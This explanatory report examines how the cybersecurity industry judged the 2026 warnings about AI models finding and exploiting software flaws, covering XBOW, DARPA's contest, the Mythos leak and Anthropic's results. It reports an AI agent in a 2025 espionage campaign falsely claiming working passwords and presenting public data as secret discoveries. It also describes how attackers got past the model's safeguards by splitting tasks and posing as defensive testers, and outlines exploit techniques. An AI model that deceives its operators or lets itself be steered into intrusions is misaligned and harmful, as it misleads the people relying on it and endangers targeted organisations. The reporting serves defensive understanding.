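# How the cybersecurity industry read the spring 2026 warnings about AI agents as attackers

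## Software flaws, exploits and AI agents before the warnings

In late March and April 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their newest models could find and exploit software flaws at a pace defenders might not match. Security companies, independent researchers and chief information security officers (CISOs) argued for much of the year about how seriously to take the warnings. Some of them were arguing about different things, because "hacking" covers several kinds of work and AI had not improved equally at all of them.

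### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. React2Shell, a vulnerability from late 2025, is a good example because almost every stage of its history has a date. React is a free library that programmers use to build websites. Version 19, declared stable on 5 December 2024 (React, 2024), can run parts of a site on the site's server. The code that decoded incoming requests for those parts contained a mistake. An attacker with no password could send a crafted request that made the server run the attacker's code.

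The mistake was in released software for 359 days before a researcher, Lachlan Davidson, reported it. If an attacker had found it first, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) describes such a case in SQLite, a widely used database program, where only attackers knew of the flaw until Google found it using intelligence about their plans.

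The React team responded quickly to the report of the flaw. According to React (2025), Davidson reported it on 29 November 2025 through Meta's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day, and a fix existed by 1 December. The team then spent two days working with hosting companies and other software projects to test the fix and set up temporary protections. Such protections are often virtual patches, which are filtering rules that block attempts to use a flaw until someone repairs the software. This period also gave attackers an opening, since each additional person who learned of the flaw could leak it.

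On 3 December the team published the fix along with an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A CVE number normally comes through the software's supplier, but if the supplier refuses or does not answer, the finder can request one from MITRE, an American non-profit that assigns many of them. Owners cannot install a fix until it is released, but attackers can learn from the release that a flaw exists, and from the repaired code roughly where it is.

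React held back the technical details, but this did little to delay attacks. Amazon saw two China-linked groups trying to use the flaw within hours of its disclosure, according to CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims*. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed that a working exploit (code, or a sequence of actions, that makes use of a vulnerability) was public by the afternoon of 4 December. The time to exploit, the industry's term for the gap between disclosure and first known attack, was less than a day.

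React2Shell was now public and a fix was available, but every machine whose owner had not updated was still vulnerable. On 8 December Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet, counted more than 165,000 addresses with vulnerable code, and the security company Wiz estimated that half of the exposed systems still lacked the fix. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had given government agencies until 26 December to update, but moved the deadline two weeks earlier. A month after the fix, attackers were still targeting systems that had not been updated, using more than 8,000 addresses, according to Decipher's *React2Shell Attacks Continue to Build* (2026).

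Fixes also attract further scrutiny. Researchers trying to get round the December patches found two more flaws, which React disclosed on 11 December. Some machines will never receive another fix. In March 2026, a scan reported in Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) found about 227,000 Microsoft web servers that were too old even for Microsoft's paid extended security updates.

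### Finding, exploiting, intruding

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different abilities. Finding one might mean reading code until you spot a line that could corrupt the computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out an input that corrupts the memory in a way that crashes the program or, much better for the attacker, runs the attacker's code. The makers of one test set of 898 real vulnerabilities told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of them would let an attacker run code, even with the standard protections switched off.

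An exploit supplies only the entry to an intrusion, which also includes movement through the network and then theft or damage. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, reconstructs hour by hour what followed entry on one Japanese server. The first intruder installed a coin miner, a program that makes cryptocurrency at the victim's expense, about nine hours after Rapid7 had confirmed the public exploit. Over the next two days, several other attackers got in and left more miners, hidden ways back in and remote-control tools. Someone also defaced the website with a notice, in four languages, urging the owner to install the fix. The owner learned of the compromise when a user of the site reported the notice.

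None of those intruders needed to find the flaw, and probably few needed to write an exploit, since good ones were free to download. They still had work to do once inside, and that work takes much longer for a spy who wants a particular company's designs than for a coin miner. The spy has to get from the first machine to the one holding the designs, collecting passwords on the way, without setting off alarms.

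Tests of AI differ in the same way. A capture-the-flag task is a hacking puzzle solved by retrieving a hidden string, usually by finding and exploiting a weakness. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a multi-step attack can run from start to finish. A model can do very well on the puzzles and still fail on the range, where an early mistake spoils the later steps.

### What an agent adds

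A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. For example, it may run a scan, read the result and choose the next step. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions, memory and limits is called the harness.

A human attacker gets tired and can attend to only one thing at a time, but an agent's owner can run a thousand copies overnight, each with its own target or its own approach to the same target. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, an account by a start-up that sells an automated hacking agent, reports that its system can scan thousands of websites at once. Running copies costs money, and XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, conceded in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that the agent was earning less from bug bounties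 than it cost to run. The company limited the agent's time on some tasks and treated anything that took more than 100 attempts as a sign that engineers should step in.

Mass attempts are also useless unless something can pick the few successes out of the failures, because language models report vulnerabilities that aren't there. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW makes this point in NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, and argues for checking every claim with ordinary software that contains no AI. XBOW's harness includes such checks. For one common type of website flaw, an automated browser visits the site to see whether the injected code ran. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws these agents find vary a great deal in impact but are all "easy to programmatically confirm". The agents were therefore strongest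 at tasks where software could easily check the result, such as crashing a program, rather than tasks where it couldn't, such as finding a file worth stealing.

### The record at the start of 2026

In June 2025 XBOW's agent reached first place in the American ranking of HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, and by August it was first worldwide, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025). It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by June. XBOW wrote that the companies had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue, but this is hard to reconcile with its own count of 208 duplicates, 209 reports marked as informative and 36 marked as not applicable. The companies had fixed 130 of the reported issues. Of the reports they graded over the previous 90 days, 54 were critical, 242 were high severity and 524, the largest group, were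 medium.

XBOW described the agent as needing no human input, but people chose the targets, and XBOW's security staff reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that such tools "excel in volume" but did not yet excel in business impact. He thought they would struggle with flaws in a company's workflow, where the attacker has to understand what the application is for. De Moor disputed the suggestion that his agent found only shallow bugs. The ranking measured success at finding flaws and proving them on live websites with the owners' permission, and did not require the agent to use them to steal anything.

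The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, tested systems that find and patch software flaws without human intervention. In the final, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs into which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The rates at the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70, which would make the final's rates 77% and 61%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152.

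Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran a conventional fuzzer, a program that feeds software altered inputs until something breaks, on the same 63 flaws. It found 34 of them without a language model, though the researchers made the task easier by pointing it only at the parts of each program that contained a flaw. The fuzzer found 30 of 40 flaws in programs written in C, but only 4 of 23 in Java. DARPA's finalists did about equally well in both languages, so the language models' contribution is clearest in Java.

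Zhang and colleagues also found that reliability strongly affected the ranking. The systems that came second and third had stopped working partway through, and one that dependably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. Harnesses therefore affect results, and in August 2025 even very good teams were building unreliable ones. To succeed in the contest, a system had to supply an input that made the program misbehave, typically by crashing it, and it did not have to break into a network. Such an input proves a flaw but is some way short of an exploit that gives an attacker control.

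That same August, Google announced the first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep, its bug-hunting agent, had found in open-source programs including the video software FFmpeg, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*. Big Sleep had found its first real flaw by November 2024 and had also made the SQLite discovery. Walker described that discovery as probably the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability, though Google's human analysts had supplied the tip.

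The maintainers who had to fix the flaws were less pleased. Michael Niedermayer, an FFmpeg maintainer, wrote to the project's mailing list that reports were arriving faster, that some were now entirely AI-generated, and that the stream of security issues was one reason the next release was late. Niedermayer (2025) asked for volunteers to help with fixes. Meanwhile, DARPA paid its finalists to keep looking for vulnerabilities in real software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

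### The espionage campaign of September 2025

All of that was authorised work, but on 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that in mid-September it had caught a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. This was the third kind of work, the full intrusion, and Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of it.

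The attackers used mostly standard open-source tools, but their harness was inventive. It split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that no copy saw anything obviously criminal. The attackers also told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. The harness recorded what the copies found, so that work could resume days later.

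The humans built this machinery, chose the victims and persuaded the model to take part. After that, their main role was to approve the move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of what data to take. In one example from Anthropic, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a way in, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. A summary of the case for general readers puts the number of such decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

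The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate of a share of tactical work, and such a measure counts an hour of automated scanning far more heavily than the two minutes in which somebody decides to attack a government agency. Anthropic could also see only what passed through its own model. It first reported thousands of requests per second in its summary, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. I don't think any of this undoes the main finding that a state-backed group handed most of the labour of real intrusions to the model, and that some of those intrusions succeeded.

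The agent was also unreliable in a similar way to XBOW. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

People following the field in early 2026 expected further advances. Anthropic said its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months and that many more attackers would adopt the same techniques, and OpenAI had warned in December about its own coming models. But most of the practitioners CyberScoop interviewed in 2025 did not expect humans to drop out of the work. Will Pearce, founder of the security company Dreadnode, described it as "still human directed", only at a higher level of abstraction. On this view, attacks would become faster and more frequent and need less skill, but a person would still choose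 the victim and decide when to attack.

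## The leak of March 2026 and the first reactions

OpenAI warned first, more than three months before the leak at Anthropic. In a post of 10 December 2025, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025), it wrote that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" a level of hacking ability that it calls High. To show the trend, it cited scores on capture-the-flag tasks, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, in November.

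### What OpenAI meant by "High"

OpenAI had defined the High level in April 2025 in its *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out what the company must do as its models grow more dangerous. A model reaches High when it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-protected target, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real attacks. OpenAI may then release the model only with strong safeguards against misuse. A model reaches the next level, Critical, when it can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or when it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

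The December post describes High a little differently. A model qualifies if it could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" a stealthy intrusion into a company or an industrial plant. Assisting requires much less capability than automating, so a model could arguably meet the December description without meeting the April one.

Axios, which saw the post before publication, headlined its story *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. "Likely" is stronger than the post's "as though each new model could", but it was a fair reading because OpenAI had written in November that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. The headline also described a capability as a risk, although a very capable model behind good safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker one that anybody can download.

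The jump from 27% to 76% is less dramatic than it looks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the technical report on the November model, says that the model tried each puzzle 16 times. It reports the results as pass@12, which is roughly the chance of at least one success in 12 tries. A model that solves a puzzle only one time in ten has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of solving it at least once in 12 independent tries. Pass@12 is a reasonable measure of what a well-funded attacker could get out of a model, provided that failed attempts do no harm, but on a live network they might set off an alarm.

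Much of the improvement was in how long the newer model could work. A process called compaction let it continue after it had filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Irregular, an outside testing company, had little time to experiment with this feature, and in its tests the newer model did slightly worse than GPT-5. Both models solved 17 of the 18 easy challenges. The newer model solved 9 of the 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. The two companies used different tasks, but the harness, the software used to run the model, probably explains much of the difference between their results.

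OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios much the same, naming the model's ability to work for extended periods as the main reason for the warning. He added that brute-force attacks of this kind would be "caught pretty easily" in any defended environment. OpenAI had not tested that claim, because its cyber range had no defenders or monitoring. On that range, the new model completed six of the eight scenarios for which OpenAI gave a result, got partway through another and failed the hardest. OpenAI judged the model still too inconsistent to rate as High.

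In February 2026, before the leak, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. It did so only as a precaution and wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Later that year, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that a newer model had reached Critical.

The security industry did not panic over the December warning. Jon Abbott, chief executive of the security company ThreatAware, responded that the best defence was still "nailing the fundamentals first", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

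### The draft about Mythos

On 26 March 2026, Fortune published *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files connected with its blog in a data store that anyone could search. Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge found and reviewed the files, which included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that might find thousands of zero-days. Anthropic's blog software made uploaded files public unless somebody changed a setting, and Anthropic attributed the exposure to human error.

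In the draft, Anthropic made two claims about hacking that later coverage often treated as one. The first was that Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", which outsiders could check as soon as they had the model. The second was a forecast that Mythos was the first sign of a wave of models able to exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". The forecast is much harder to check because it depends on models other companies had not yet released and on how quickly thousands of organisations would repair their software. The passages Nolan quotes contain no test scores for either claim, only the statement that Mythos did "dramatically" better than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, on tests that included cybersecurity.

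Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that the model existed and described it as a "step change", with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity". It said it was being deliberate about the release because of the model's strength. It called the files early drafts and did not repeat the forecast about defenders in the statements Fortune printed. Axios and CNN went on to quote that forecast, which Anthropic had written but had not yet chosen to publish.

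The draft also contained a plan to give selected organisations the model first, so that they could strengthen their code before attackers had anything similar. A company would do this if it believed its own forecast. But the draft was also part of a product launch, and security companies were among the likely buyers. Higgins, a reporter for the trade outlet IT Brew, quoted Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, as calling it "already a known fact" that most security companies would use Anthropic's models. The share prices of security companies still fell after the leak.

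### The last days of March

The leak coincided with the RSA Conference, the security industry's annual gathering in San Francisco, where almost every exhibitor was selling products that used AI. The day after Fortune's story, CyberScoop published *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), an interview with three well-known figures at the conference. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the incident-response company Mandiant, who now ran a start-up called Armadin, expected "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". Armadin builds agents that break into networks, and Mandia described them as devastating in the wrong hands.

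Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the start-up Corridor, told Otto that the discovery of flaws had "gone exponential" and that AI companies had thousands of bugs they lacked the capacity to verify or patch. But he said AI could not yet routinely turn those bugs into working attack code that gets past the protections on modern processors. He thought that ability might be another six months or a year away, and expected it to spread widely once Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, caught up with the American models of that spring.

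On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". Axios gave no starting probability and did not say how large an attack had to be to count, so the warning can't be scored as a forecast. One person briefed on the coming models told Axios that such an attack could happen within the year. The column compared the new agents to an infinite warehouse of criminals who never sleep, and claimed one person could now run campaigns that once needed whole teams.

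Axios overstated the main precedent, the espionage campaign of September 2025, by writing that AI agents had hacked roughly 30 targets when they had broken into only a handful. The column also mixed in a separate worry, that employees were connecting their own agents to company systems, which opened new ways in for attackers. It cited a poll in which 48% of security professionals ranked agentic AI as the top "attack vector" for 2026. An attack vector is a route into a system, so many respondents may have been thinking of their own companies' agents.

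Axios called Mythos "a hacker's dream weapon". In *Weaponized Intelligence*, the security company Palo Alto Networks used the same phrase and predicted that within six months such a weapon would be available to anyone with a credit card and computing power.

### Kramer's argument

Shlomo Kramer published the fullest version of the industry's case, *Mythos and Beyond*, on 31 March (Kramer, 2026). Kramer had co-founded Check Point, which pioneered the commercial firewall in the 1990s, and was now chief executive of Cato Networks, which carries its customers' network traffic through its own cloud and inspects it on the way. In his account, attacks have always depended on human researchers, who find vulnerabilities and build tools to exploit them, and human operators, who use those tools against a victim. He argues that AI agents will take over both jobs.

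Unlike experts, software can be copied, so the numbers of known flaws and capable attackers both rise. The flaws include zero-days and published flaws that owners have not yet fixed, and Kramer expects a "tsunami" of them. There are more capable attackers because an agent that does an operator's work can attack many victims in parallel and carry each attack through several stages.

Finally, Kramer argues that patching all of a large company's security equipment and piecing together attacks that span it are already difficult for people, and will be impossible once agents do the attacking. Such a company typically has firewalls, remote-access gateways and other devices spread over its branches and data centres, plus separate services that filter its cloud traffic. Each records only part of an attack. If an intruder gets in through a branch office's firewall, logs in to a cloud service with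 a stolen password and then copies files from a data centre, three different products might each record one slightly odd event, and nobody would connect them.

In the same post, Cato launched a product called Agentic Security Researchers, whose two halves match the two human roles described at the start of the argument. Kramer concludes that companies need a single network and platform with agents built in, which is what Cato sells.

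Kramer has a product to sell but may still be right, and the evidence available in March 2026 supported some steps of the argument better than others. XBOW's agent, Big Sleep and DARPA's contest had already shown that software could do much of the researcher's work. The September campaign had shown an agent doing most of an operator's labour, though not making the main decisions. Kramer writes that both jobs "will be agentic", then in the next sentence that software agents can do them now, and cites no test or incident for either claim.

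More flaws would also not necessarily lead to more attacks. React2Shell alone had given criminals who only wanted to install coin miners plenty of targets. A glut of new flaws would matter more to attackers who need to get into a particular, well-maintained network. If defenders find the new flaws first, attackers will never get to use many of them as zero-days, although every published fix adds to the patching that Kramer worries about.

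Scattered defences are a real problem, but a company could also deal with it by collecting the records of its existing equipment in one place. Kramer gives no figures comparing how companies with scattered and unified defences fared against the same attacks. This step in Kramer's argument leads to the product, and it has the least evidence.

### What CNN's experts said

Kramer reached a much larger audience a few days later through CNN. *Anthropic's next model could be a 'watershed moment' for cybersecurity*, by Gold and Lyngaas, placed the leak "last week" and cited the Axios column, so it appeared no earlier than 29 March. The financial news site Benzinga was quoting it by 3 April, so it most likely came out in the working week of Monday 30 March.

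Kramer told CNN that "the agentic attackers are coming" and called this "a watershed event in the history of cybersecurity". He based the claim on Mythos and the models he said would follow it: the next OpenAI model, the next Google Gemini and, a few months later, the open-source Chinese models. The Chinese models matter most because nobody can withdraw a model that attackers have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic can refuse to serve attackers, as it did in 2025 when it banned the accounts behind the espionage campaign. If Kramer was right about the order, Anthropic's caution over Mythos would give defenders only some months to prepare.

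Kramer also told CNN that defenders would need an "army of good guys" to fight the "army of bad guys", and would have to run as fast as they could just to stay in the same place. That forecast is milder than the Cato post's, because it implies that defenders who adopt AI would roughly hold their position.

Evan Peña, who runs offensive security at Armadin, agreed that AI was making it possible to exploit vulnerabilities almost as soon as someone discovered them. But he said the models lacked a human hacker's sense of which information in an organisation was most worth stealing. Mandia, Armadin's founder, had sounded less reserved a week earlier, when he told Otto that an agent inside a network could read technical manuals faster than any person and design an attack to fit the equipment it found. The two statements are compatible, because an agent can test its understanding of a manual but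 not its guess about which of 40,000 documents a competitor would pay for.

Joe Lin co-founded Twenty, which sells offensive cyber capabilities to the American government. He told Gold and Lyngaas that people must remain "firmly in control of decisions and outcomes". CNN presented this as the view that humans will always have a role in an AI attack. But the quotation is about how governments should build weapons, and a criminal gang has no reason to follow that advice if it can do without people. Lin also warned that China and other rivals might use leaks of American models to improve their own cyber weapons.

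Eyal Sela, director of threat intelligence at Gambit Security, said AI gave hackers of varying ability "superpowers" by reducing the technical knowledge they needed. Sela's example was a Russian-speaking criminal who had used Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek in a campaign against more than 600 firewalls. Sela showed CNN chat logs in which the criminal asked Claude to build a web page for managing hundreds of targets. That is a routine programming job, which suggests that such criminals already knew of working attacks and used AI for the programming and bookkeeping that let one person run them on a large scale.

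All four of these people worked for companies that sold security or hacking services, and Anthropic did not respond to CNN. But the alarm that week extended beyond vendors. Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, judged in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (Uren, 2026) that computers were now "incredibly good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities" and expected chaos in industry. He concluded that the American government's cyber agencies needed access to the models of every domestic AI company, since nobody could tell which would end up ahead.

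### One agent against hundreds of hackers

In the CNN article's boldest comparison, Gold and Lyngaas wrote that a single AI agent could scan for vulnerabilities and potentially use them "faster and more persistently than hundreds of human hackers". The sentence before it refers to "some experts", but none of the four people the article names makes the comparison in the words CNN printed, and the article cites no measurement for it. The closest statement on record from that fortnight is Mandia's remark to Otto that agents work across hundreds of threads at once, but a thread that runs one command is not equivalent to a person.

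Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI's Next Models Could Be A 'Watershed' Event For Cybersecurity* (2026), a story produced partly with AI tools, soon repeated CNN's claim without the words "could" and "potentially". In its version, agents "can identify and exploit system vulnerabilities faster and more persistently than human hackers", though it also left out CNN's "hundreds".

The number means little in any case, because "a single agent" is not a fixed quantity. Its owner can run it for ten minutes or a month, and can let it start copies of itself. A better comparison is how much an attacker pays for each confirmed flaw or completed intrusion with agents and with people. The sentence also combines several claims, each of which needs its own test.

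One claim is that agents find vulnerabilities faster than skilled people do. Testing this would mean giving both the same code and budget, then counting the flaws that someone else has confirmed, excluding duplicates and weighting the rest by severity. Raw counts mislead, as XBOW's did. By late March the claim already had a good deal of support, and Stamos regarded it as settled.

Faster exploitation is a separate matter. In a laboratory, it means less time between a known flaw and an exploit that works with the normal protections switched on. Stamos thought AI had not yet mastered this step. In the wild, the usual measure is the time to exploit, but for the most attractive flaws, such as React2Shell, that was already down to hours before Mythos. If AI speeds up exploitation, the effect should show more clearly among less attractive flaws, which attackers used to exploit only after weeks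 or not at all. Attackers would then exploit a larger share of published flaws.

An agent doesn't get tired, but its persistence is useful only if the extra hours produce something. A tester can check this by giving an agent more time on a cyber range and seeing whether it gets further or repeats its mistakes. OpenAI's results with compaction suggested that longer runs did help. However, that range had no defenders, and Matin's remark implies that persistence would give an agent away. Mandia's answer is that agents can slow down to human speed to avoid triggering alarms. An agent that does this is no longer faster than a person on that network, although its owner can still run it on a thousand others at the same time. A fair test therefore needs active defenders, and it should record how often they catch the agent as well as how far it gets. Kramer (2026) returned to speed in August in *The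 godfather of Israeli cybersecurity*, writing that an agent can carry out thousands of actions in a fraction of the days or weeks that a human insider's attack takes. The number of actions doesn't show how effective an agent is, however, since most of them may achieve nothing.

The remaining claim is that attacks need fewer people. Axios described one person doing the work of a team, while Sela described an unskilled person doing the work of a skilled one. Evidence for Sela's version would be criminals completing attacks plainly beyond their own skills. To check Axios's version, investigators can count the human decisions in an intrusion, as Anthropic did for the September campaign. Testers can go further by giving a model only a goal and recording each time a person has to step in. If Peña was right, the model would complete the technical stages of such a test but need help at the end to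 decide which files to take.

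## The April 2026 announcements and the security firms that took part

On 7 April 2026, twelve days after the leak, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published the test results missing from the draft. It gave the model only to selected organisations, for defensive use. Several were security companies. They were among the first outsiders able to check Anthropic's claims, and they also stood to gain if customers believed those claims.

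### How Anthropic looked for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness. A researcher puts a program and its source code in a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, then gives the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be and runs the program to test the guess. It finishes by either reporting that it found nothing or writing a bug report with a demonstration.

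The researchers point each copy of the model at a different file so that hundreds of copies don't all find the same bug. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. The copies start with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

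A model's review of its own findings is a weak safeguard, but most of the flaws the researchers looked for were memory errors, which ordinary software can detect. Anthropic had earlier reported 112 such bugs, found by Claude Opus 4.6, to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and all were real. No such detector exists for logic errors, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, and Carlini and colleagues concede that they cannot check reports of those errors nearly as well.

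Their best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that often runs firewalls. In 1998 its developers added code to track data that arrives out of order. The code left out a check, which was harmless by itself, but it also contained a second mistake that could crash the machine if a single number met two seemingly contradictory conditions. Without the check, an attacker could send a number so extreme that the computer's arithmetic wrapped round and made both conditions true. Anyone able to connect to the machine could crash it remotely, but not take it over.

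Anthropic ran its harness on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The runs found the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings, which works out to a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

### From flaws to exploits

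In March, Stamos thought AI might need another six months or a year before it could routinely turn bugs into attack code that gets past modern protections. Anthropic's main evidence on this point was a Firefox test described in the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories. The model had to turn them into an exploit that copied a secret, which required running its own code. It had five attempts for each category, 250 in all. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partial control another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had managed two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

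The model did not have to find these bugs, and Mozilla had already fixed them in Firefox 148. The test also ran only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that confines malicious code in the real browser, which critics soon pointed out. Nearly all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate of complete success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that lists the values in the system card's charts. Opus 4.6 produced no complete exploits in that version of the test.

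So the 181 mainly measures how reliably Mythos Preview could recognise and exploit two very good bugs. That reliability is valuable to an attacker, who often needs only one good bug. But the test can't show how often the model would break into the browser people actually use.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence on exploits was stronger. In one internal test, the models made one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash on a five-level scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten separate targets, all fully patched. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but the model had to find the flaws itself.

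In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker anywhere on the internet complete control of certain servers. Nobody helped it after the first request. Carlini and colleagues admit this was an unusually easy target, because the protections that would normally have blocked such an attack did not apply to that code.

Mythos Preview had more difficulty with Linux. It found flaws in the kernel, the core of the system, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's several layers of protection kept the model from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it gained full control by chaining together two, three or four flaws.

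The researchers also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The two that Anthropic described in detail relied on a permission that is switched off on most well-secured machines. Even so, Stamos's estimate of six months to a year now looked too long, at least for a company with Anthropic's model.

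Carlini and colleagues write that they did not train the model specifically for these abilities, and that the abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, other companies' models will gain similar abilities as they improve, even if the companies aren't trying to build a hacking tool. Kramer expected rival and Chinese models to follow, which depends on something like this being true.

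There was less evidence that Mythos Preview could carry out a whole intrusion. According to Anthropic, outside testers found that it was the first model to finish one of their private cyber ranges, a simulated corporate network that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks from start to finish, though the ranges had no active defenders. The model failed on another range that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

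Anthropic's published forecast was also milder than the one in the leaked draft. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they eventually did from fuzzers. They expect a difficult period first, of unspecified length, in which attackers might have the advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly.

### Where "thousands" came from

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement for a general audience, says without qualification that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. But in the technical post, the researchers write that they are "unable to state with certainty" that the flaws are as serious as the model rated them.

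The number is an extrapolation from 198 reports that professional security contractors reviewed by hand. Mythos Preview had rated the severity of every flaw it reported, and the contractors agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of the cases they reviewed and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the other reports held up equally well, Mythos Preview had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

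Critics soon objected that too much rested on 198 reviews. A random sample of that size would be large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points on the 89%. How Anthropic chose the reports matters more. It did not describe them as random, and it sent its most serious findings to reviewers first. Those findings might be clearer cases than the rest, or come from a few programs that the model handled especially well.

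Outsiders could not settle the question by examining the flaws, because the software's maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret. Anthropic did publish cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that does not reveal its contents. Anthropic promised to release each of these reports within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw, and anyone can then use the hash to check that the report has not changed since April. But the hashes cover only a small number of the flaws, and outsiders cannot use them to verify what the reports contain until the reports are released.

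### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, which had eleven launch partners. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were security companies. The others were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

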